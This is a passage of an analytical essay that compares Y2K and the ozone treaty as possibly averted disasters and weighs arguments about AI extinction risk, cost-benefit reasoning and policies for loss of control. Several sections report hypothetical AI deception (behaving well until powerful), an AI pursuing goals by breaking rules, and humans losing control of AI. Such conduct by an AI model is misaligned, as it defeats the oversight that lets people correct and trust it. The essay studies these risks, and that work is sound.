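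The claim of prevention is still much better supported, because it rests on a process that the UN's Ozone Secretariat describes step by step, rather than on the outcome. Sunlight breaks the chemicals down high in the atmosphere and releases chlorine and bromine atoms, which destroy ozone. Over Antarctica, clouds that form in extreme cold speed this up, and a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps the cold air. The result is the ozone hole that opens there every year. The hole is a partial failure in the sense used above, but scientists have been measuring it by satellite for decades.

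In *What would have happened to the ozone layer*, Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world with no controls on the chemicals that deplete ozone. They based the simulation on the link between these chemicals and ozone loss, which they say laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models had by then firmly established. Their model combined the chemistry with the movement of air and the absorption of sunlight, so that a change in one affected the others. They let production of the chemicals grow by 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years.

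In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The polar losses, which today are seasonal, last all year. Ozone in the lower tropical stratosphere holds steady until about 2053 and then falls almost to zero within five years, because changes in the circulation cool the air enough to start the reactions now seen over Antarctica. By 2060, the summer radiation that causes sunburn has more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes.

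The simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, rather than forecasting what people would really have done. Production might have grown more slowly than its assumed 3% a year, which would presumably have delayed the damage, and it is hard to believe that governments would have let two thirds of the ozone layer disappear without acting. Any claim about Y2K without repairs has the same problem, since staff would have started fixing systems as soon as they failed. But critics of the ozone simulation can change an assumption they reject and run the model again, which nobody can do with the claim that Y2K would have been a catastrophe or the claim that it would have been a nuisance.

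Judging the treaty by its results alone would be misleading. Someone who looked only at the Antarctic ozone hole would have praised the treaty in 2025 and doubted it in 2026. The 2025 hole was among the least severe in over two decades, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency. At its worst, 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, more than a quarter below the 1990–2010 average. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979.

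The Ozone Secretariat attributes the large hole of 2026 mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, which the weather disturbed less than usual. Scientists can test this explanation because they can measure the vortex and the ozone separately. Without those measurements, it could sound like an excuse, much as "herd immunity" did to Quiggin. The hole was large, but ozone concentrations inside it stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s, as one would expect if the ozone-depleting chemicals were declining and the vortex was unusually strong.

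Ozone depletion has also been studied far more than Y2K. According to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), hundreds of scientists contribute to the UN's assessments of the ozone layer, and the executive summary of the latest is 55 pages long. Quiggin points out that the Australian Senate's report on Y2K, which concluded that the money had been well spent, was five pages long.

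| Kind of evidence | Y2K | Ozone layer |
|---|---|---|
| Places that prepared less | Several, but spillover blurs the comparison | None, because everyone shares one atmosphere |
| Tests beforehand | Clocks set forward on individual systems | Laboratory measurements of the chemistry |
| Partial failures | Faults that escaped repair | The Antarctic ozone hole |
| Measured mechanism | Known for single programs, unknown for society as a whole | Known well enough to simulate the whole atmosphere |

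Pinker is right to count the ozone hole as a problem that was dealt with, but he needs a reason to call it a success and Y2K a delusion. His main argument about Y2K is that those who did nothing were fine too. This can't distinguish the two cases, because the ozone treaty protected everyone and so left no unprotected group for comparison.

A better test for Pinker would be whether anyone had established how the danger worked and how large it was. He uses a similar test when he argues that few programs were at risk. Ozone depletion clearly passes. Y2K passes only in part, because engineers had shown how individual systems would fail, sometimes seriously. Pinker's claim that the threat was barely more serious than a doomsday prophet's sandwich board would need evidence that the failures would have stayed small and separate, and the claim that the repairs averted a catastrophe would need evidence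 that the failures would have spread.

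## Past false alarms and motives as grounds for doubting a warning

Finding out whether a danger is real takes time and expertise, and most people who hear a warning have little of either. Many instead take the shortcut of looking at how similar warnings turned out, or at what the person giving the warning stands to gain. Critics of the warnings about AI use both shortcuts.

### A century of failed prophecies

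The political scientist John Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, treats the fear of AI as the latest in a long series of fears. After the First World War, prominent people said the next war would wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a nuclear war, but the Cold War ended with scarcely a shot fired. Mueller says alarmists then turned to Japan, China and terrorism, and were finally "left with AI".

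Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, makes a more careful case. Landau-Taylor finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse before 1918. Victorian intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. Since then the feared cause has kept changing. People feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, then nuclear winter. At different times they also feared overpopulation, resource depletion, pollution and global warming.

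Landau-Taylor thinks these fears follow much the same pattern. Intellectuals describe something that would end civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound. Some of them then argue, on weaker assumptions, that it could happen within a decade or two. Activists, journalists and novelists drop the caveats. After 20 or 30 years most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

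Landau-Taylor accepts that each prediction needs judging on its merits. He cites the record to show how easily intellectuals and the public can accept a weak argument for doom. If they have believed many false stories, the fact that many clever people now fear AI is poor evidence that they are right. This is the best version of the track-record argument, and it is a good reason to examine the case for AI risk closely. He advises looking for a leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". He also thinks the technology of 2026 is not especially close to destroying civilisation, but the failure of earlier prophecies does little to support this view, because it is a judgement about technology.

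Neither essay mentions Y2K, though it would fit both lists. Most prophecies of doom fade away without a clear public moment of failure, and careful prophets avoid giving dates. But Y2K had a date that everyone knew, which makes it unusually easy to remember as a failure.

### How critics choose their examples

Mueller and Landau-Taylor chose their examples knowing how each had ended, and so did James Lewis in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS. Lewis presents the fear of AI as the latest in a long line of panics, all of which he says were mistaken. His list includes the fictional "zombie apocalypse" and a pundit's 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people. Lewis counts the prediction as a failure because Covid-19 killed 7 million, but the pundit was right about the main point, that the next pandemic would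 be deadly.

The warnings made between the world wars are harder to dismiss as false alarms. The British politician Stanley Baldwin was wrong to say that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. But the war came, bombers burned cities, and by Landau-Taylor's estimate about 7% of Europe's population died, so Baldwin's error offers little reassurance about other warnings of disaster.

All three writers also describe dangers that people may have averted. Landau-Taylor counts pollution among the failed prophecies, then explains that wealthy countries made their industries clean up during the 1970s. Lewis says nuclear war did pose an existential threat, which governments reduced by dismantling weapons. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". These cases don't prove that the warnings caused the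 action, but a danger that people reduced is a bad example of an imaginary one. Scientists can sometimes tell whether a danger was reduced or imaginary, as they did with the ozone layer.

Lists of past false alarms leave out the warnings that people ignored and that proved right. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including radiation and asbestos. Doctors reported the first radiation injuries in 1896, and the first credible warning about asbestos came in 1898. The agency's list has the opposite bias, since it consists of cases where people should have acted sooner.

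In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter for the same agency, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had called needless regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and later evidence showed with high confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases qualified, including the American swine flu scare of 1976 and the sweetener saccharin. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

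So few cases qualified partly because of the definition. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but Hansen and Tickner exclude it because no regulator acted on it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, argued that an earlier version of the study labelled highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating a statistical association as a proven cause. If every unsettled case turned out to be a false alarm, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to nearly 40%. The cases were mostly hazards such as chemicals and food additives, so neither figure is a base rate for predictions of human extinction. The study does show that checking a list of supposed false alarms can shorten it a great deal.

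### What happens when averted disasters join the list

Suppose that a critic lists ten warnings, all of them false alarms. Someone else adds four warnings about real dangers that people averted, and then six that people ignored and that came true. The numbers are invented:

| Warnings on the list | The disaster happened | The danger was real |
|---|---|---|
| Ten false alarms | 0 of 10 (0%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
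| With four averted disasters | 0 of 14 (0%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| With six ignored warnings as well | 6 of 20 (30%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |

Adding the averted disasters leaves the middle column at zero but raises the last column to 29%. The middle column could help someone bet on whether the next predicted disaster will happen, provided that people respond to the new warning about as well as they did to the old ones. Someone deciding whether to respond needs the last column, because it gives the share of warnings that were worth acting on.

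Y2K could go in either group. If it is one of the ten false alarms and the averted-disaster reading is correct, moving it would raise the final figure from 50% to 55%. Deciding where it belongs requires studying the bug and the repairs. Every other entry needs the same kind of study, so compiling an honest track record takes a lot of the work that the shortcut was meant to save.

### Which past cases resemble AI

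A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to judge how likely a new one is to turn out a certain way. AI belongs to several, and they point in different directions:

- Predictions that a technology would end civilisation have all failed so far.
- Warnings from scientists about weapons that their own field made possible include nuclear weapons, which even Lewis considers an existential threat.
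- Past forecasts that general AI was close were wrong, as Landau-Taylor notes. This is a reason to distrust confident dates, but it has little bearing on whether such an AI would be dangerous.
- When people have met less capable species, the other species has often done badly. Those who fear AI tend to prefer this class, though animals did not design the humans who displaced them.

Reference classes still have some use in estimating AI risk. The economist Robin Hanson, who has estimated risks from historical trends, apparently defends them in a comment on *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, complaining that critics who call the resulting rates arbitrary offer "no other basis for estimating such rates" and appeal only to uncertainty. The complaint is fair, because anyone who rejects every historical comparison still has to start from some number, and the bare possibility of disaster is compatible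 with almost any number. A sensible forecaster could start with a range that covers several classes and then rely mainly on evidence about AI itself.

Historical rates are also less useful when a danger is growing. If an engineer warns every winter that a corroding bridge may collapse, and it stands for nine winters, we should suspect that it is stronger than the engineer thought. But the rust is still spreading, so the tenth winter could be more dangerous than the first. Landau-Taylor agrees that technology's power to destroy has grown since 1918, which makes the past century an uncertain guide to the next. However, an engineer who had said each year that the bridge would certainly fall by spring would deserve much less trust.

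Mueller notes that today's warnings are less certain than Morgenthau's. He jokes that if AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within a decade and humanity survives, the alarmists can say that they were "90 percent right". Survival would indeed be weak evidence against them. Someone who put the risk at 10% thought survival 90% likely, and a sceptic who put it at 1% thought survival 99% likely, so survival favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1.

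Many such forecasts would be a better test. If 30 independent warnings each had a 10% chance of coming true, there would be only about a 4% chance that all 30 would fail (0.9 to the 30th power). Thirty failures would be good evidence that the forecasters were exaggerating. However, this test works only if someone would survive to record a warning that came true.

### Why survivors never count an extinction

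A list of past predictions can never include a correct prediction of human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. This is an observation selection effect, in which the evidence people can see depends on their being there to see it.

If 1,000 worlds each faced a 10% risk of extinction per century, about 349 would still have people after ten centuries. If the risk were 1% per century, about 904 would. In both cases, historians in every surviving world would record ten centuries without an extinction.

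Some philosophers hold that the survivors can infer nothing about the risk from having survived, since they could not have observed anything else. Others cite an example by the philosopher John Leslie, in which a prisoner faces a firing squad and every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed a hit, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By this reasoning, survivors who began by thinking the two risk levels equally likely should now be 72% confident in the lower one (904 / (904 + 349) ≈ 72%), whereas on the first view they should stay at 50%. Neither answer matters much for AI, because none of humanity's past centuries contained a highly capable AI.

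Because of the selection effect, the fact that no prediction of extinction has ever come true is weaker evidence against a new one than it appears, since a correct prediction would have left nobody to record it. But people would survive most of the disasters on these lists and could record them. The zoologist Paul Ehrlich popularised the idea that overpopulation would bring mass starvation and collapse in the 1970s. The failure of that prediction is full-strength evidence against new warnings, as is the failure of Y2K forecasts of a worldwide recession. The selection effect also gives no reason to think that extinction is likely, since people in a perfectly safe world would have seen no extinction either.

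### Who gained from the Y2K warnings

The other shortcut is to question the motives of the people giving the warning. Quiggin says the people selling Y2K repairs amplified an existing worry and did not lobby much for government programmes. He doesn't attribute the overspending to a plot by consultants. He was harsher about consultants "with an axe to grind" in *The misallocation of scepticism*, a blog post he wrote as John Q (2006), but he still didn't think they were the whole explanation.

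His main explanation is blame. A manager who suggested waiting for failures would gain little if this saved money, but could be blamed for any breakdown that looked like Y2K. A manager who ordered full repairs ran almost no risk, because a quiet New Year could always be credited to the repairs. Lawsuits made the imbalance worse, because American jurors were hard on organisations that knowingly ignored a small risk, and the two-digit year was easy for them to understand. Nobody seems to have sued an organisation afterwards for spending too much.

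In Quiggin's view, scepticism was therefore a public good. Everyone would share the savings if a sceptic was right, but a sceptic who was wrong would personally suffer the consequences. He suggests giving somebody the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church did with its "devil's advocate" when considering candidates for sainthood, though he doubts this would have prevented the overspending.

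This account is more convincing about managers than about countries. Quiggin thinks the threat of lawsuits helps explain why English-speaking countries did the most. But according to Slate, Denmark and the Netherlands, which do not have a common-law tradition, spent about as much per person as the United States.

Thomas, who sold Y2K services, admits that some suppliers and consultants with something to sell exaggerated the threat, as did people who wanted headlines. Thomas adds that exaggeration was partly "a necessary step" to get attention and speed up the work. Someone who exaggerates for that reason may sincerely believe in the danger, so exaggeration alone doesn't prove that a warning is a scam. Thomas also thinks it is completely wrong to use Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on other dangers, such as climate change.

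People's statements are better evidence of what they believed when they had nothing to sell. A commenter on Quiggin's blog post recalled a poll in an online Y2K discussion group, taken when most members were IT professionals. The scale ran from 1, "the lights stay on", to 5, the end of civilisation as we know it. A score of 3 meant a lot of overtime with nothing much breaking, and the average was between 3 and 4. This is one person's memory of a self-selected group, but it suggests that many professionals were sincerely worried.

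Another commenter, Nathan Williams, had worked for a Y2K auditing firm in 1999 and seen about 10,000 date-handling bugs in eight months. Williams concluded that they were "just noise" compared with the other bugs that organisations already lived with. This testimony deserves extra weight because Williams's job had depended on the bugs mattering.

### Who gains from warnings about AI

Y2K consultants sold repairs, so fear of the bug brought them customers. AI companies, by contrast, warn about the product they sell, which is much less common. Hansen and Tickner describe industries recruiting scientists and media experts to cast doubt on hazards linked to their products.

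Several critics regard the AI warnings as marketing. Pitcher (2026), in *AI alarmism is all too human*, writes that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill us all. He thinks the scare stories help to attract investment. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, likewise blames the industry for the story that AI could destroy humanity. Such warnings make some commercial sense, because investors may conclude that a product that might end the world is powerful enough to make them rich. A company that warns can also present itself as the responsible one, or hope for rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

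The contrast with Y2K is imperfect because some computer suppliers had sold the faulty systems and then sold the replacements. Thomas was particularly irritated that programmers who had created many of the faults earned very high salaries.

AI developers also have strong reasons to play risks down. A company that says its product might kill everyone invites regulation and lawsuits, and may frighten off customers. Slowing down would cost it money immediately. The European Environment Agency observed that with older hazards, the costs of prevention were usually clear and came soon, and it was obvious who would pay them, while the harm from doing nothing came later and was spread more widely.

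Quiggin's account of blame applies only partly to AI. AI safety campaigners could claim credit if nothing went wrong, just as Y2K managers could. But those managers feared being sued within weeks of a known date, whereas if AI wiped out humanity, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. If Quiggin is right, the threat of blame pushed organisations towards too much caution over Y2K, but it would push AI companies towards too little caution about extinction. For smaller harms, which leave victims able to sue, the threat of lawsuits could have much the same effect as it did in the 1990s.

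The people warning about AI do not all have the same motive. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) describes deeply divided factions, some worried about the far future, some about harms that are already happening, and others after business revenue. Marketing also does not explain well why people would keep warning about AI as they leave the industry's companies. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026). The letter was about several connected crises, not only AI. People who resign may have other reasons to seek attention, but they are no longer paid to promote the company.

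Ball (2026) raises a different objection to insiders in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, published in the magazine The New World. He argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. He has a point about forecasts. But if we dismiss insiders for being too close to the technology and outsiders for knowing too little about it, nobody could give a credible warning.

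In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) offers a better way to treat such witnesses. Jacob Coxon, who had worked for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, said on television that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus thinks viewers needn't worry about that scenario, but he rejects the attacks on Coxon's character. He separates what Coxon could know from working there, such as what people at the two companies commonly think, from claims outside Coxon's expertise.

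### How far to discount a witness

A simple calculation shows how much a motive should matter. Suppose that there are 100 possible hazards, of which 20 are real. Before anyone gives a warning, each has a 20% chance of being real. Three invented witnesses then assess all 100:

| Witness | Warns about real hazards | Warns about harmless ones | Chance that a hazard is real, given the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
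| Careful expert with nothing to gain | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16/24 ≈ 67% |
| Consultant who sells repairs | 18 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 18/82 ≈ 22% |
| Employee who could lose a job by speaking | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 8/10 = 80% |

The consultant warns about nearly everything, so the warning raises the chance of the hazard only from 20% to 22%. The warning is almost worthless as evidence, but it does not reduce that chance. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to ignore what someone says and look for other evidence, not to believe the opposite. Likewise, if a developer would call its product safe whether or not it was, customers learn nothing from that assurance.

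Lewis does not look for other evidence. He writes that the question is not whether the people warning about AI are right, "since they are not", but why they say it. His explanations, which include companies' desire for attention, might account for a mistake, but he first has to show that the warnings are mistaken.

With Y2K, anyone could have collected some of that other evidence. A shopkeeper who distrusted the consultants could have tried a card expiring in 2000 on a Visa terminal, and the consultants' fees would not have affected whether the terminal accepted it.

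## Repairing in advance or fixing on failure

A warning that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Anderson put the chance of serious national disruption at 5%, by which he meant that it "quite probably" would not happen but was "worth making a contingency plan". His plan for Cambridge cost almost nothing. If the power or water failed in January, the university would send its students home and teach the lost term later in the year, as it had done during outbreaks of plague. Checking every computer in the country was a far more expensive response to the same risk, so it needed a stronger justification.

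### When prevention pays

The standard rule compares the cost of prevention with the average loss it avoids. Prevention pays if:

probability of disaster × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

Suppose Y2K repairs cost $300 billion worldwide and eliminated a 5% chance of disaster. The repairs were worth the money if the disaster would have cost more than $6 trillion ($300 billion / 0.05).

The result changes if some repairs mattered more than others. Suppose that $60 billion went on critical systems and removed 80% of the risk, while the other $240 billion removed the remaining 20%:

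| Part of the work | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the disaster would have cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical systems | $60 billion | 80% | $1.5 trillion |
| Everything else | $240 billion | 20% | $24 trillion |
| All of it | $300 billion | 100% | $6 trillion |

Assuming a loss of $3.2 trillion, the highest estimate that Australian ministers saw, the work on critical systems would have cost $60 billion and avoided an average loss of $128 billion. The rest of the work would have cost $240 billion and avoided $32 billion. Repairing the critical systems in advance could therefore have been worthwhile, even though the programme as a whole cost more than it saved.

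The split between critical systems and everything else is invented, and the 5% comes from Anderson's rough guess about Britain. If the true figure were 0.5%, every threshold in the table would be ten times higher. Anderson was also forecasting the outcome with repairs already under way, so he presumably thought the danger without them was greater than 5%.

The rule also ignores small failures and side benefits such as newer computers. It treats a 5% chance of losing $6 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $300 billion, whereas people who buy insurance would consider the 5% chance worse.

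### Quiggin's case for waiting

The alternative was to fix on failure. Quiggin points out that software had always been full of bugs and organisations had learned to live with them. Leap years must have upset date calculations many times since the 1960s, and staff had patched the programs or worked by hand for a while without the public hearing about it. Where a failure would have been intolerable, engineers usually added an independent backup or made the system fail safely. Level crossing gates, for example, close when the power fails.

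Quiggin therefore saw no reason to treat one kind of bug so differently from the rest. A commenter on his anniversary essay mentioned the mess that wrong capital gains calculations would have caused. Quiggin replied that such calculations "go wrong all the time for all kinds of reasons" and that people mostly fix them afterwards.

He does not set out formal conditions for this policy, but it needs four things to be true:

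- Somebody notices the failure.
- The damage stays limited until they do.
- They can repair the system and put right most of the harm.
- Too many other systems do not fail at the same time.

Most office software met all four conditions. PathLAN did not meet the first, because it kept producing plausible results with the wrong ages. Another commenter illustrated the second by saying that you can replace a light bulb when it fails, but should not wait for a veranda to collapse under your guests.

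Large banks might not have met the third condition. Anderson knew of systems that were essential for trading and might take a long time to fix. Regulators normally rescue a failing bank by getting a stronger one to take it over, and he thought this would be much harder if the failed bank had no working computers.

In the same comments, a software engineer who had worked on laboratory systems in the late 1990s raised the problem of simultaneous failure. Blood samples spoil and some tests are urgent, so even a short stoppage creates a backlog. If all blood-testing instruments had failed at once, many patients might have suffered.

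Quiggin told the programmers that they were confirming his view, because he had always exempted mission-critical systems. This is a fair reply to most of their examples. But his policy depends on identifying the critical systems correctly beforehand, and a hospital could easily have overlooked a small program that had worked for ten years. Even an organisation that plans to leave most faults alone needs to do some checking in advance.

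### Which AI failures people could repair

Many AI failures can be fixed after they happen. When New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law, the error made headlines, and the city could correct the chatbot or switch it off. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mention this example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their paper makes the strongest argument for handling AI risks in roughly this way.

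Narayanan and Kapoor call their policy resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm. It is more demanding than fix on failure because it includes preparing beforehand to limit the damage. They would put most of the defences outside the AI model. If criminals use AI to write fraudulent emails, for instance, spam filters and browser warnings can still stop the fraud, as they do when a person writes the email. Defenders can also use AI to find weaknesses in their own software before attackers do.

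Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach to work against an AI that pursues the wrong goal. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anybody trusted it with something important. They regard deception, where an AI behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, and better AI helps them detect deception.

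Their essay contains two reasons to be less confident. They say it is fairly easy to tell whether a product was to blame for a car accident, whereas researchers still dispute the harm from social media and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to be more like social media, which would make failures hard to recognise. They also warn that when many products rely on one model, attackers can exploit the same weakness in all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They use this to argue against confining powerful AI to a few companies, but it also means that many AI products could fail at once.

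The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied to them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), arguing that cautious institutions do not control how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a diagnostic tool, but one study had already found that 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any institution arranging it. If people hand over important work this casually, an AI may not have to prove itself on unimportant work first.

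The group also doubts that ordinary defences would hold against an AI far more capable than people. A good password will stop a petty criminal but not a determined intelligence service. Spy agencies therefore worry about the loyalty of their own staff, however good their computer security is. By the same reasoning, developers should make sure that an AI does not want to harm people, rather than count on stopping it. The AI Futures Project accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's defences might work indefinitely if AI never became that capable, so the disagreement is largely about how capable AI will become.

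Whether people could recover from an AI failure also depends on how bad it is. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, divide cases in which humans lose control of an AI into three degrees:

| Degree | What it means | Could people fix it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, fairly easily |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but perhaps at great cost |
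| Strict loss of control | Permanent and of the greatest severity, such as human extinction | No |

The term "loss of control" does not tell us whether repair is possible, because sources use it differently. Stix and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI leaves open the possibility that people regain control, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes a situation with no clear way to regain it.

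Fixing on failure makes sense for deviations but can't work for a strict loss of control, since nobody would be left to do the fixing. In the hard cases between the two, it depends on people noticing trouble early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes human oversight wearing away gradually, with people dismissing some of the signs as "glitches". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that in the worst cases, people might be unable to detect an incident, trace its cause or recover from it. They conclude that monitoring AI systems in use is necessary but not enough.

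Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. Many of the experiments used artificial settings, which may not show how the systems would behave in real use. Better evidence about the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to get, because no responsible researcher would test them under realistic conditions. Someone who insists on conclusive evidence before acting might therefore get it only when a disaster happens.

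### Probabilities that nobody can check

The rule for prevention requires an estimate of the event's probability, but Pinker objects that a probability for an unprecedented event only reflects somebody's confidence. Statisticians sometimes try to get a better estimate by plotting past wars or cyberattacks by size and extending the curve to larger ones. Pinker replies that the few extreme cases are too scattered to show where the curve goes.

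Narayanan and Kapoor develop the objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash from the records of thousands of similar drivers. Astronomers have never recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how often one happens from the many small impacts and the physics. Forecasters of human extinction by AI have neither similar cases nor a reliable model, so they rely on judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record in forecasting. The participants had months to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

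A good track record also doesn't show which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. But under a common scoring method, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster was better.

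They are right that multiplying a guess by a large loss does not make it any less of a guess. But a government still has to decide what to do, and doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is small or the available measures would not help. The AI Futures Project complains of the "paradoxical assumption" that people who are uncertain enough should behave as if they were safe. It recalls that in early March 2020 some commentators still thought a Covid pandemic too speculative to worry about, because it required assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. (It concedes that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910.)

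Pinker applies his objection inconsistently. He considers nuclear war a real threat that deserves immense effort, although nobody can replay history to find its probability either. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, according to the AI Futures Project.

People can also use the rule without settling on a probability, by working out how high it would have to be for prevention to pay:

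probability needed = cost / (share of the risk removed × loss)

With a loss of $3.2 trillion, the invented Y2K figures give a break-even risk of 2.3% for repairing the critical systems and 37.5% for repairing everything else. Someone who didn't know whether the risk was 3% or 30% could still have approved the critical repairs and refused the rest.

This is less helpful with AI, because we also have to guess what share of the risk a measure would remove. It works best for cheap measures that would be useful in any case. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend several of these "no regret" policies, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers. They want a much better justification for policies that restrict freedom, and argue that a state should not impose these based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a sensible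 reason for caution, but taken strictly it would also have ruled out Covid restrictions while reasonable people still doubted that there would be a pandemic.

### The harm done by false alarms

Pinker also objects that precautions can be dangerous as well as wasteful. He says that fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. The American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. President George W. Bush said that the country could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. Pinker adds that the great powers refuse to rule out using nuclear weapons first, partly because they want the option of using them against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism.

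Iraq is his best example, because Bush's argument works only if one ignores the war's harm and expense. A proper calculation has to count a precaution's price and all the harm it does, including deaths. It also has to allow that the precaution may increase the danger, as an arms race can.

A false alarm over Y2K could itself have caused harm. By December 1999, Anderson thought the main direct risk to Britain was public panic. About 370,000 people there depended on insulin. One medical practice had started giving most of its highly dependent patients 90 days' supply of medicines instead of 30, and if every practice had done the same, supplies would soon have run out. Anderson also worried that ministers might use an old civil defence scheme to cut off ordinary telephone lines. This would have convinced people that the disaster had arrived, and might eventually have caused power cuts, because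 the electricity companies relied on telecommunications. Neither the shortage nor the shutdown happened.

These examples are good reasons to respond to a warning carefully, but they don't justify ignoring it. Stockpiling insulin and testing a hospital's computers were both responses to the Y2K warnings, but only stockpiling could have left diabetics without medicine.

The harm from a false alarm about AI would depend on the precautions taken. If the danger turns out to be imaginary, money spent on testing models will have been largely wasted, but there will have been little other harm. Limiting powerful AI to a few licensed developers would be riskier. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would concentrate power, deprive defenders of useful tools and make AI more dangerous in the long run. They also admit that making AI widely available could release a superintelligent system that nobody could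 control. A mistaken belief that AI is safe could therefore do great harm too, but Pinker's examples include only mistaken beliefs that something was dangerous.

Pinker also worries that talk of doom makes people give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. The survey does not show that warnings caused this attitude, and the Y2K warnings were followed by an enormous collective effort.

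### When the imagined loss is enormous

Human extinction creates a problem for the rule, because a large enough loss can justify any cost. Suppose someone values the lives of all the people who might ever live at a trillion trillion dollars. A programme costing $1 trillion would then be worth it if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than one in a trillion. Nobody could tell a reduction that small from no effect, or from a slight increase in the risk. An opponent could therefore claim that the programme slightly increases the risk, and use the same valuation to argue that it must be stopped.

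Shulman and Thornley, who support spending much more on preventing catastrophes, recognise this problem. In a chapter on longtermism, the view that the long-term future should weigh heavily in our decisions, they say that one prominent longtermist argument "overshoots" because it implies that people alive today should make extreme sacrifices to reduce existential risk. They argue that democratic governments therefore cannot base policy on it, but that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much higher spending.

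The economist Charles Jones does such a calculation for AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, counts only people who are already alive. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. This is more than a year of American output per person. No programme would remove the whole risk, so Jones multiplies three factors to get a rough minimum for spending:

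effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The 180 is the value of an average American's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. The 0.01 is the percentage by which the risk would fall from its current level if spending rose by 1%. The result is roughly the share of national output worth spending. In the full model, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output a year is justified in most of the cases considered. For the United States alone, that is about $290 billion a year, nearly as much as the $300 billion total assumed above for Y2K repairs worldwide.

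Because this calculation treats the loss as finite, the probability matters again. If the risk were 0.01% instead of 1%, the rough formula would give 0.018% of output, a hundredth as much. A sceptic and a believer could both use the formula and reach very different budgets, and neither would have to give up everything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk.

The least well-supported number in Jones's model is the effectiveness of spending. In the main version, Jones assumes that half of the risk can be removed and that spending a full year's output would remove half of that portion. Nobody has measured either figure. Jones accepts that spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and the money achieves little. Even a high risk would not justify paying for safety work that did nothing.

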